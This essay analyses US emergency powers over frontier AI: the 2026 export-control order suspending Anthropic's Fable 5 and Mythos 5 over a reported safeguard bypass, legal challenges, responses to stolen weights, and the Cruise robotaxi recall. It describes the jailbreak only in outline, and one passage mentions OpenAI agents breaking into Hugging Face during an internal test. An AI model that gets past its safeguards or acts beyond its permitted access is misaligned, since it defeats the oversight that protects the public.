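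National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross then called a White House meeting, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order. President Trump approved it although he worried that it could slow innovation, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in BeInCrypto's *Amazon Warning Triggered Anthropic’s Shutdown of Claude Fable and Mythos Models*.

The government and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had. Officials told Politico they had spent about 24 hours trying to persuade the company to take Fable 5 down voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The legal order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m., so even by this account Anthropic had more than four hours'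 warning.

In the letter, Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. Anthropic wrote the same evening that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way round the safeguards (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

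The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Many customers build its models into their own software, so a request from an American firm may come from a foreign employee. The shutdown cut off some of the people best placed to study the danger. UK AISI was evaluating the models when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic's foreign researchers could not lawfully use the model the company was trying to fix.

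### How serious the danger was

David Sacks, by then a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already used it, according to a Semafor report relayed in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. The basis for this suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic says nobody in the White House raised it with the company.

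Anthropic gives a very different account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), where it reports testing several older and weaker models and finding that they could identify the same flaws. All the models it tried could also reproduce the code that exploited one of the flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who seems to be the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report, said the technique should never have led to export controls. The blogger thezvi quotes her at length in *The Once And Future Fable #3* and agrees, though he also thinks the White House needs the power to take a model like Fable offline when it has a good reason.

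The published evidence favours Anthropic. Much of it comes from the company itself, but Moussouris had no obvious stake in the dispute, and the government has not published a technical case.

While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought so highly of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the government needed to act within a day. But CAISI has not published its assessments, so outsiders have only Anthropic's summary.

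Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he allowed the organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He left the controls on Fable 5 in place and reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation by BIS. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

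As the dispute ended, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside government testers, and notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. An agreed scale would have been useful on 12 June, when the company and the government disagreed about whether a jailbreak technique was trivial or serious.

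### Why giving a foreigner access might be an export

Export controls are licensing rules for goods, software and technical information that could help a foreign military or another adversary. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most of the controls on civilian technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations.

US export rules can apply even when nothing leaves the country. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the regulations treat that as an export to the person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The reasoning is that a foreign engineer who studies a secret design in California can take the knowledge home. The rule does not apply to US citizens or permanent residents.

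The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally publishes a list of controlled items. It can act faster by sending an "is-informed" letter to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a stated export. The requirement takes effect at once. The company can still apply for a licence, but it breaks the law if it exports without one. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before publishing a broader rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

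Lutnick relied on two provisions, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

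Both provisions are about risk, so the government does not have to wait for harm before using them. They are therefore attractive when a model is found to have a dangerous capability, which most US reporting laws and response plans do not cover.

### Objections to the order

The most important objection is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Industry has relied on those opinions since, and they were still on the BIS website in June. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

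Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies the same reasoning to foreigners inside the United States. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and someone who sends Fable 5 a question sees only the answer, not the weights or the source code. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can distill a model by asking it millions of questions and training a copy on the answers. But the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it, so distillation probably doesn't count as a release either.

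*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), considers a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If a model writes working attack code for a foreign user, the answer itself might count as technology, and the user has plainly received it. However, Lutnick restricted the whole model, not particular answers. To justify that, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

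The order had a stronger legal basis where it covered foreign employees who could handle the weights. Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both treat the weights as the part of a model that most clearly counts as technology. An order limited to the weights would have let customers keep using Fable 5.

Another objection is that Lutnick's order covered every foreigner in the world, while Section 744.22 deals with military intelligence services in a short list of countries. The government could answer that an intelligence officer from one of those countries can easily open an account through a company in a friendly country. Even so, Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

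Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also questioned the procedure in a letter posted by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice before it treated the models as an emerging technology, as they believed the 2018 act required. They also asked what evidence there was of a military-intelligence use, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first.

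Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House hearing in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that such evaluations were CAISI's job. He acknowledged that other agencies had not formally reviewed the letter but said that no such review was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). That may justify the procedure, but it does not explain why remote access counts as an export.

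Kessler also told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. That knowledge may be the most lasting effect of the order against Anthropic. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, another AI developer released new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. After what happened to Anthropic, developers have a strong reason to agree to such requests, whether or not a court would uphold an order.

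### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

A customer, not Anthropic, sued the government over the order. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had built its platform on Fable 5, and some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June it asked a court in Washington to cancel the order, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm.

Legion argued that no statute authorised the order. It relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the doctrine as central to the Supreme Court's decision in February 2026 against Trump's emergency tariffs. Legion probably concentrated on the claim that Commerce had exceeded its powers because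 Congress has excluded most decisions under the 2018 act from the ordinary law on court review of federal agencies.

The court never decided the case because Legion voluntarily dropped it after Commerce withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July). The outcome does not prevent Commerce from sending a similar letter to another developer or protect such a letter from challenge. A short order is likely to end before a judge can rule on it, so the legal question could stay open through several more emergencies.

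### Other emergency powers

Three older laws might give the president a different way to restrict a model. Lutnick's letter relied on none of them.

The **Defense Production Act** of 1950 lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other business and allocate materials, services and facilities if he finds this necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. To control the distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must also find that it is scarce and essential to defence. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, an allocation directive can require a company to stop making something or stop using a facility.

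Congress wrote the act to deal with shortages. A president who wanted to use it to stop a dangerous model could say that the model's data centre was scarce and that the military needed it, but a judge might see this as a pretext. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

The act is better suited to obtaining information. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on their most powerful models, though the Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* warned that courts might strike down this use. In February 2026, defence officials reportedly threatened to use the act to make Anthropic accept wider military use of its models.

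The **International Emergency Economic Powers Act** of 1977 lets the president block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. He must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Unlike under the rules that Lutnick used, the government would not have to prove an export. US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services.

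But the president would have to point to foreign hackers who might exploit the flaw, because a flaw in an American company's model is not in itself a foreign threat. The Berman Amendment also stops him from using the act to restrict "informational materials", which include books and films. Legion argued that they also include Fable's answers. After the Supreme Court's ruling on tariffs, judges may be less willing to read the act broadly.

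**Section 706 of the Communications Act** of 1934 is much blunter. If the president proclaims a war or a threat of war involving the United States, he can close wire communication facilities or place them under government control. A proclaimed national emergency is enough for radio facilities. The act defines wire communication broadly, so a government lawyer might argue that the definition covers a data centre's cables and network equipment.

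However, Congress had telephones and telegraphs in mind, and an AI emergency in peacetime would not meet the condition for wire communications. Closing a data centre's connections would also cut off every other customer there, possibly including hospitals and banks. A model already running there would not need those connections to continue.

The administration used another power against a developer in 2026, but it was not designed to stop a model. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under a procurement law, after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The label barred defence contractors from using the models in their government work but did not restrict other customers. A federal judge in California rejected the measures in August, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures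 against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A narrower case over a different rule was still pending in Washington then.

### Models that foreigners never use

The June order would not have stopped a developer from offering a model to customers whose US citizenship it had checked. Lutnick's letter did cover an "in-country transfer", but in export law this means a change of user or purpose within a single foreign country, so the term did not restrict use within the United States.

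If the developer keeps the model for its own research, an export order could bar its foreign employees from the project, but the remaining staff and any AI agents already at work could continue. The order might even make an accident more likely by removing engineers who understood the model.

| Power | Model offered only to US citizens | Model used only inside its developer |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Could not stop it | Could bar foreign staff only |
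| Defense Production Act | Perhaps, by allocating scarce computing power | Perhaps, on the same argument |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Only through a foreign interest in the transaction | Very doubtful |
| Section 706 | In war or a threat of war, by cutting connections | Could not stop it running |

The export power may also weaken with use. After the shutdown, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to identify which users were foreign nationals and review those users' access (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). If developers and their customers build reliable nationality checks, another order like June's will leave the model running for Americans. That would be less disruptive, but it would not stop an American criminal from using the model, or an agent from misbehaving without any foreigner's involvement.

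If a developer refused to stop using a dangerous model internally, the White House could threaten its government contracts or publicly criticise it. That might well work, but the government would have to rely on a strained reading of one of the emergency statutes to compel the developer to stop.

### A power written for the purpose

Rasser proposes that Congress create an AI security agency with a narrow emergency power. If there were a credible and acute threat, the agency would carry out a 72-hour review and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to obtain independent confirmation of the danger and give written reasons within 30 days, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. The agency might require only a repair and closer monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, but could limit access for a more serious one. Companies could challenge an order in court.

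Critics worry that the industry would capture such an agency or that politicians would misuse it. Rasser replies that this already happened in June, when one company's private report to a cabinet secretary prompted the shutdown of another company's product. Anthropic also wants a legal process. A few days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. Kessler, by contrast, told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

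Rasser's case is persuasive, but 72 hours is a long time to wait if an attack is already under way. In June the government went from Jassy's call to a binding order in about a day. Congress could allow an immediate order that expires after three days unless the review supports it, which would keep the speed of the June response and still force officials to show their evidence. Congress should also state that the power covers models that developers use only internally. Rasser is mainly concerned with models headed for public release, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

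## Responding to stolen or leaked model weights

A developer whose model weights are stolen or leaked cannot switch off the copy. US criminal law covers most ways of stealing weights, but a prosecution takes years and does not delete the copy. Since 19 November 2026, no US export rule has specifically controlled model weights. As far as is publicly known, nobody had stolen the weights of a leading frontier model by early December 2026, so the response to such a theft is untested.

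### Why a stolen copy is harder to stop

If someone uses a developer's online service to plan an attack, the developer can close the account, tighten its filters or withdraw the model, but none of these steps affects a stolen copy. The thief can also retrain the copy to stop refusing dangerous requests, which takes far less computing power than training the original.

A rival can also imitate a model without stealing its weights, by training its own model on the original's answers, which is called distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The developer can interrupt distillation by blocking the accounts that send the questions, and the imitation may lack some of the original's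 abilities, whereas a copy of the weights is exact.

The confirmed leaks of weights involved weaker models. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights on a public forum. Meta sent takedown notices to websites hosting copies, but the files kept circulating. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models. The Mistral leak, and probably the LLaMA one, came from someone with legitimate access to the weights.

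### The first hours

The developer first has to confirm that the weights have left its systems. A large model's weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, so copying them over a network should show up in traffic logs, unless the thief copies them slowly or carries them out on a drive. Meanwhile, the developer would cut off the accounts involved and preserve the logs.

The developer should next call the FBI, though it may have no legal duty to do so. SB 53 covers stolen weights only if death or injury results, and the reporting rule under CIRCIA is not yet in force. A developer that offers its model in the EU may have a separate deadline there for reporting a security breach. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messages the year before, and that the company told neither the FBI nor the public because its executives believed the hacker had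 no link to a foreign government. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models, but a developer whose weights were stolen could wrongly conclude the same about the thief.

Cloud companies could then look for the copy. They can check for accounts linked to the intruder's internet addresses, or for new customers renting many AI chips. They can also search for the file's digital fingerprint, but this will miss a copy that has been changed at all or is on a disk the customer has encrypted. The FBI can, without going to court, require a cloud company to preserve records for 90 days while agents seek a warrant for their contents. The company should save the evidence before it closes a suspicious account.

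The FBI would study the traces of the break-in to judge who has the weights, and the intelligence agencies would look for signs of the model abroad. Horizon notes that a June 2026 memorandum puts the Director of National Intelligence in charge of priorities for intelligence on foreign AI, including adversaries' models. CAISI, which already tests foreign models, could compare a suspicious foreign model's answers with the original's. Similar answers would not prove theft, because distillation can also produce them.

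### The export control that came and went

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created a classification for model weights, 4E091. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains that 4E091 covered the weights of closed models, those whose weights the developer keeps private, trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Exporters needed a licence to send such weights to any country.

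The rule did not cover published weights, or closed models less powerful than the best published one. Companies based in the United States or 18 allied places could also send weights abroad without a licence, except to China and other countries under arms embargoes, if the facility storing them met certain security standards. Under a related provision, the United States claimed control over closed weights trained in other countries on chips subject to US rules.

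Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. BIS sent a partial repeal to the White House on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

The AI Diffusion Rule therefore remained legally in effect. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that Commerce's announcement that it would not enforce the rule was itself a rule that should have been submitted to Congress. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) confirmed that the AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, was still in effect. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) warned exporters of weights that the government has five years to bring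 a case, although a company could argue that it had relied on the announcement.

BIS repealed the rule on 19 November 2026. The repeal removed both 4E091 and the provision on foreign-trained weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The June order against Anthropic had already ended, so in early December no published rule required a licence for frontier weights as a class.

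Some general export rules still apply if weights count as technology or software, as they probably do. For example, an exporter needs a licence to send almost any technology to North Korea or to a Chinese military intelligence service. BIS can also send another letter to a single company, or temporarily classify unlisted items under 0Y521. Mayer Brown suggests 0Y521 could give all developers a common threshold.

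### Criminal charges and the Entity List

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal a trade secret, or to acquire one knowing that it was stolen. The maximum prison sentence is 15 years if the offender means to benefit a foreign government and 10 years for ordinary commercial theft. Weights should qualify as a trade secret if the developer took reasonable measures to protect them. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to break into a computer to obtain information.

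Neither law works quickly. Google engineer Linwei Ding began copying files containing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres in May 2022, but a jury did not convict him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets until January 2026.

The Commerce Department can act sooner through the Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutes and people that exporters may not supply without a licence. A committee of officials from several departments can add a name by majority vote, without a trial, if specific facts point to a significant risk to national security or foreign policy. In October 2018 the department listed Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker accused of using secrets stolen from the American company Micron. American equipment suppliers withdrew and production stalled. A US judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024, more than five years after the listing.

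Jinhua was vulnerable to the US Entity List because its factory needed American machines and engineers. A laboratory with stolen weights and enough chips could run the model without further supplies, so listing it would hurt its future business more than it would limit its use of the stolen model.

| Case | Main illegal act | Who could face charges or listing | What could stop the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
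| A foreign spy steals weights | Computer break-in; economic espionage | The spy; the institute or company that receives the weights | Seizing or disabling every machine that holds them |
| An employee posts weights online | Possibly trade-secret theft | The employee | Nothing, once many people have copies |
| A foreign firm rents servers to run stolen weights | Knowingly possessing a stolen trade secret | The firm; perhaps the data centre or its chip supplier | The data centre, by ending the rental |

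### A spy steals the weights

The law is clearest on stolen weights, but enforcing it is unlikely to recover them. A hacker who copies weights for a foreign intelligence service breaks both criminal statutes. The Justice Department could charge the hacker within months, but the hacker would be arrested only if careless or unlucky. The department charged five Chinese military officers with economic espionage in 2014, and none is known to have stood trial.

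If the weights pass through a rented server in a friendly country, police there might seize the server before the weights move on. Once the weights reach a foreign government's own computers, the United States would have to rely on diplomacy or a covert cyber operation. Even if the operation succeeded, the United States could not rule out other copies.

### An employee posts the weights online

An employee who leaks weights on principle might escape both statutes. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to open a file do not break the computer fraud law by using it for a forbidden purpose. An engineer who works with the weights every day may well have that permission. The ordinary trade-secret offence requires an intention to provide an economic benefit to someone other than the owner, and a leaker who wanted everyone to have the model could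 deny having that intention. A prosecutor might answer that rival companies would obviously profit. The developer could also sue the employee for breach of contract.

Export law is even weaker after a public leak. Under section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules do not cover unclassified technology or software that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting on an open website can make it available in this way, and the section does not specify whether the owner must have agreed. Commerce could argue that stolen weights still carry legal restrictions, so they do not count as published. A user could reply that the test is whether the public can get the file. The user's reading seems closer to the text, though the point is unsettled.

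Leaked weights that counted as published would also have been exempt from 4E091. If the leaked model was more powerful than any open model, every weaker closed model would have become exempt too, at least on a literal reading. One leak could therefore have ended most of the control on weights.

Websites may remove copies of the weights if the developer asks, as some did for Meta. But file-sharing networks have no central operator to ask, and people who have already downloaded the weights can keep running them.

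### A foreign firm rents servers

Suppose a Chinese company obtains stolen weights and rents machines in Malaysia to run them. If it knows the weights were stolen, it commits a trade-secret offence under US law, provided an act furthering the offence took place in the United States. The data centre's operator can end the rental in minutes, so this is the easiest case to interrupt. But someone has to tell the operator what the customer is running, and the company may have another copy in China.

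For years, Chinese companies could apparently rent advanced chips abroad that they could not lawfully buy, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS now claims that its 2023 rules already barred some of this. The November rule more clearly requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the restriction covers indirect access through intermediaries, and chips that a data centre already owns if it later begins such a service. Data centres that were already providing such a service have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

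The rule's threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance is too high for most cases of stolen weights. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals roughly 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. A server with eight of these chips provides about 1% of that. A frontier model may need several servers, but a thief could run several copies and stay well below the limit. The rule would matter more if the thief wanted to train a successor or run thousands of agents.

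It could also fail in court, because the objection to the June order, that remote access is not an export, applies here too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority.

### Whether export controls work after a leak

The best argument for export controls after a theft is that a stolen model still needs chips to run. Fewer chips mean fewer copies running at once, and the threat of being added to the Entity List may keep large companies from offering the model to customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) threatens to list foreign companies that help others evade the bureau's November rule.

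These measures limit how widely people use a stolen model, but they do not recover it. Licensing rules do not stop thieves, who do not apply for licences, and BIS worried in 2025 that copied weights could go anywhere in the world instantly.

The repeal of 4E091 may still matter for companies that later handle stolen weights. Export rules forbid anyone from knowingly storing or servicing an item that someone else exported illegally. Under 4E091, a cloud company that knowingly hosted unpublished stolen weights could have broken that rule. Now the government would first have to show that another licence requirement applied to the original export.

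Commerce could restore part of this protection by stating that an unauthorised leak does not count as publication. It has already made exceptions to the published-information rule for some encryption software and for files used to make guns. Such an exception would give reputable hosts and cloud companies a reason to refuse the model, though it would not stop criminals.

Preventing the theft would be much more effective. The security standards attached to 4E091 would have protected weights stored abroad, but they were dropped with the rest of the rule. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but lets them choose the protections.

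## Recalling a product that contains AI: cars, medical devices and the Cruise crash

US regulators have much more power over an AI system inside a car, a medical device or an aircraft than over a model on its own. They can usually force the product out of use, sometimes within a day. In October 2023 California took Cruise's driverless taxis off its roads 22 days after one of them dragged a pedestrian, and a nationwide recall followed. But these powers cover only the product, and as of early December 2026 no US safety regulator clearly had the power to withdraw a general-purpose model from everything that used it.

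### The crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) mostly owned, ran a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a pedestrian crossing and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It then pulled forward about 20 feet, at up to 7 miles per hour, with her underneath.

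Cruise's software caused the second movement. After many kinds of collision, a Cruise car would pull over to clear the road. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

Much of the public record of the next day comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and GM hired to investigate the company's dealings with officials. Cruise (2024) released the firm's findings the following January. At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, an engineer told colleagues in a company chat that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise met the first officials later that morning. The staff who gave the briefings planned to play a 45-second video and wait for questions, without bringing up the dragging.

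| Office | First briefing, 3 October | What Cruise disclosed | Full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety agency | 10:30 a.m. | Video cut out; no mention of dragging | Received 3 October, 1:40 p.m. |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues driverless permits | 11:30 a.m. | Video in dispute; no mention of dragging | Received 13 October |
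| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides | About 12:30 p.m. | Telephone call; no mention of dragging | Received 19 October |
| San Francisco transport, police and fire officials | 3:30 p.m. | Clear video; Cruise answered questions about the movement | Watched 3 October |

That afternoon Cruise also sent NHTSA a written crash report that left out the dragging, although the agency required a description of events after the crash. The paralegal who drafted it did not know about the dragging. Cruise repeated the account in a second report on 10 October and stated that there were no updates. It described the dragging in a third report on 3 November, after GM urged it to.

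The DMV and Cruise disagree about how much of the video the DMV saw. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage it was shown on 3 October ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played the full version, or tried to, over a bad internet connection. A search of the presenter's computer did not show which version was played. Either way, nobody from Cruise told the DMV about the dragging. The DMV learned of the car's second movement from another government agency, which its order does not name.

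The law firm Quinn Emanuel found no proof that employees meant to mislead anyone, though some recalled a colleague's relief that the DMV had not noticed. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators. Smith (2024), a law scholar, noted that its findings also leave out GM's internal discussions. The U.S. Department of Justice says Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. That admission makes the firm's generous reading harder to accept.

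### Why the state acted before the federal agency

The DMV asked for the full video on 10 October and received it on 13 October. At a meeting on 16 October, it accused Cruise of having misled it. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and for driverless testing, with immediate effect. Cruise could still test cars with a human safety driver.

NHTSA received the video ten days before the DMV did. It opened an investigation on 16 October but had not ordered any cars off the road when California acted. California acted first mainly because it needed much less proof.

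Cruise could operate in California only with the DMV's permission. To suspend that permission, the DMV had to determine that the vehicles were not safe for public operation or that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It relied on both grounds. The DMV wrote in its order only that the cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and it did not have to find how often the fault would recur. Cruise had five days to request a hearing, but a request would not delay the suspension, and police could impound any car that kept running.

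NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, so NHTSA has no approval to withdraw. To force a recall, it must show that a vehicle has a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, and if the manufacturer refuses, the government may have to prove the defect in court. In 1983, for example, the government sued GM over brakes that allegedly locked on its X-cars. The government lost in 1987 and again on appeal the next year.

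A single crash would have been weak evidence for such a case. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. Its cars had driven just over five million miles in total. Cruise owned the driving records and simulations behind the estimate and took about three weeks to review them.

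A permit doesn't guarantee a quick response, though. The CPUC also had authority over Cruise's service, and *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2023) described the two agencies' jurisdictions as overlapping. Yet the CPUC did not order Cruise to explain itself until 1 December, 60 days after the crash. The DMV's suspension also applied only in California. Cruise's cars in other states stopped carrying passengers without a driver only because the company paused its whole driverless fleet on 26 October.

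### The federal recall process

A federal vehicle recall can pass through six steps:

1. NHTSA gathers complaints, crash reports and news of possible defects.
2. It opens a preliminary evaluation to decide whether the problem deserves more work.
3. If so, its engineers carry out a deeper analysis.
4. If they find a safety defect, NHTSA normally asks the manufacturer to recall the product.
5. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA publishes an initial decision, hears arguments from the company and the public, and can then order a recall. The company can contest the order in court.
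6. The manufacturer notifies owners and fixes the defect free of charge.

Most recalls never reach the fifth step. A manufacturer that decides its product has a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days, even if the agency has not started an investigation. Officials call the recall that follows voluntary, although the law requires the company to report and fix the defect.

Cruise filed its recall of 950 driving systems on 2 November 2023, and NHTSA published it on 7 November. Cruise or GM owned all the cars and the remedy was a software update, so nobody had to take a car to a garage. With the update, the car in the crash would have stayed still after it first stopped.

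According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), investigators examined 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified and found five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injuries. They closed the case on 14 January 2025, almost 15 months after opening it, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations.

### The penalties

The later penalties were mostly for incomplete reporting. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the company had reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four of them. It also had to submit a plan to correct its reporting, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. In November 2024 it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine, and federal prosecutors agreed to defer prosecution on condition that it improved its compliance. Cruise had offered the CPUC $75,000 to settle its case, and the commission eventually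 imposed $112,500.

Together these penalties came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company of GM's size. Losing the California permits did far more damage. Cruise cut 24% of its workforce in December 2023, and GM stopped funding its robotaxis a year later. The threat of losing a permit therefore gives a company a much stronger reason to be frank with a regulator than fines do.

### Crash reports since June 2025

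NHTSA's Standing General Order has required reports on crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. The order covers driverless systems and Level 2 driver assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed while a person supervises. It applies if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed the deadlines for reporting crashes from 16 June 2025. A company now has five calendar days after learning of a crash to report it if someone dies or goes to hospital, if the vehicle hits a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user, or if an airbag inflates. It must report other crashes of driverless vehicles monthly. NHTSA described the same deadlines in a May 2026 notice. The previous version of the order required a first report within one day for the most serious crashes and an update on the tenth day, according to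 Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

Under the current rule, Cruise could have waited until 7 October to file its first report. A company with five days has less excuse for leaving out something its engineers already know, so the longer deadline may produce better reports. But five days is too long if the same fault could injure someone else that night, and NHTSA would have to depend on a telephone call or a news story to learn of the crash sooner.

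Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep the written description of a crash confidential, which Consumer Reports criticises in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. Cruise left the dragging out of its written description. If the description stays secret, a witness or a city official cannot point out what is missing.

### Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

Waymo, which shares an owner with Google, has since recalled its driving software several times. Much of the process now takes place inside the company, as its freeway recall of June 2026 shows.

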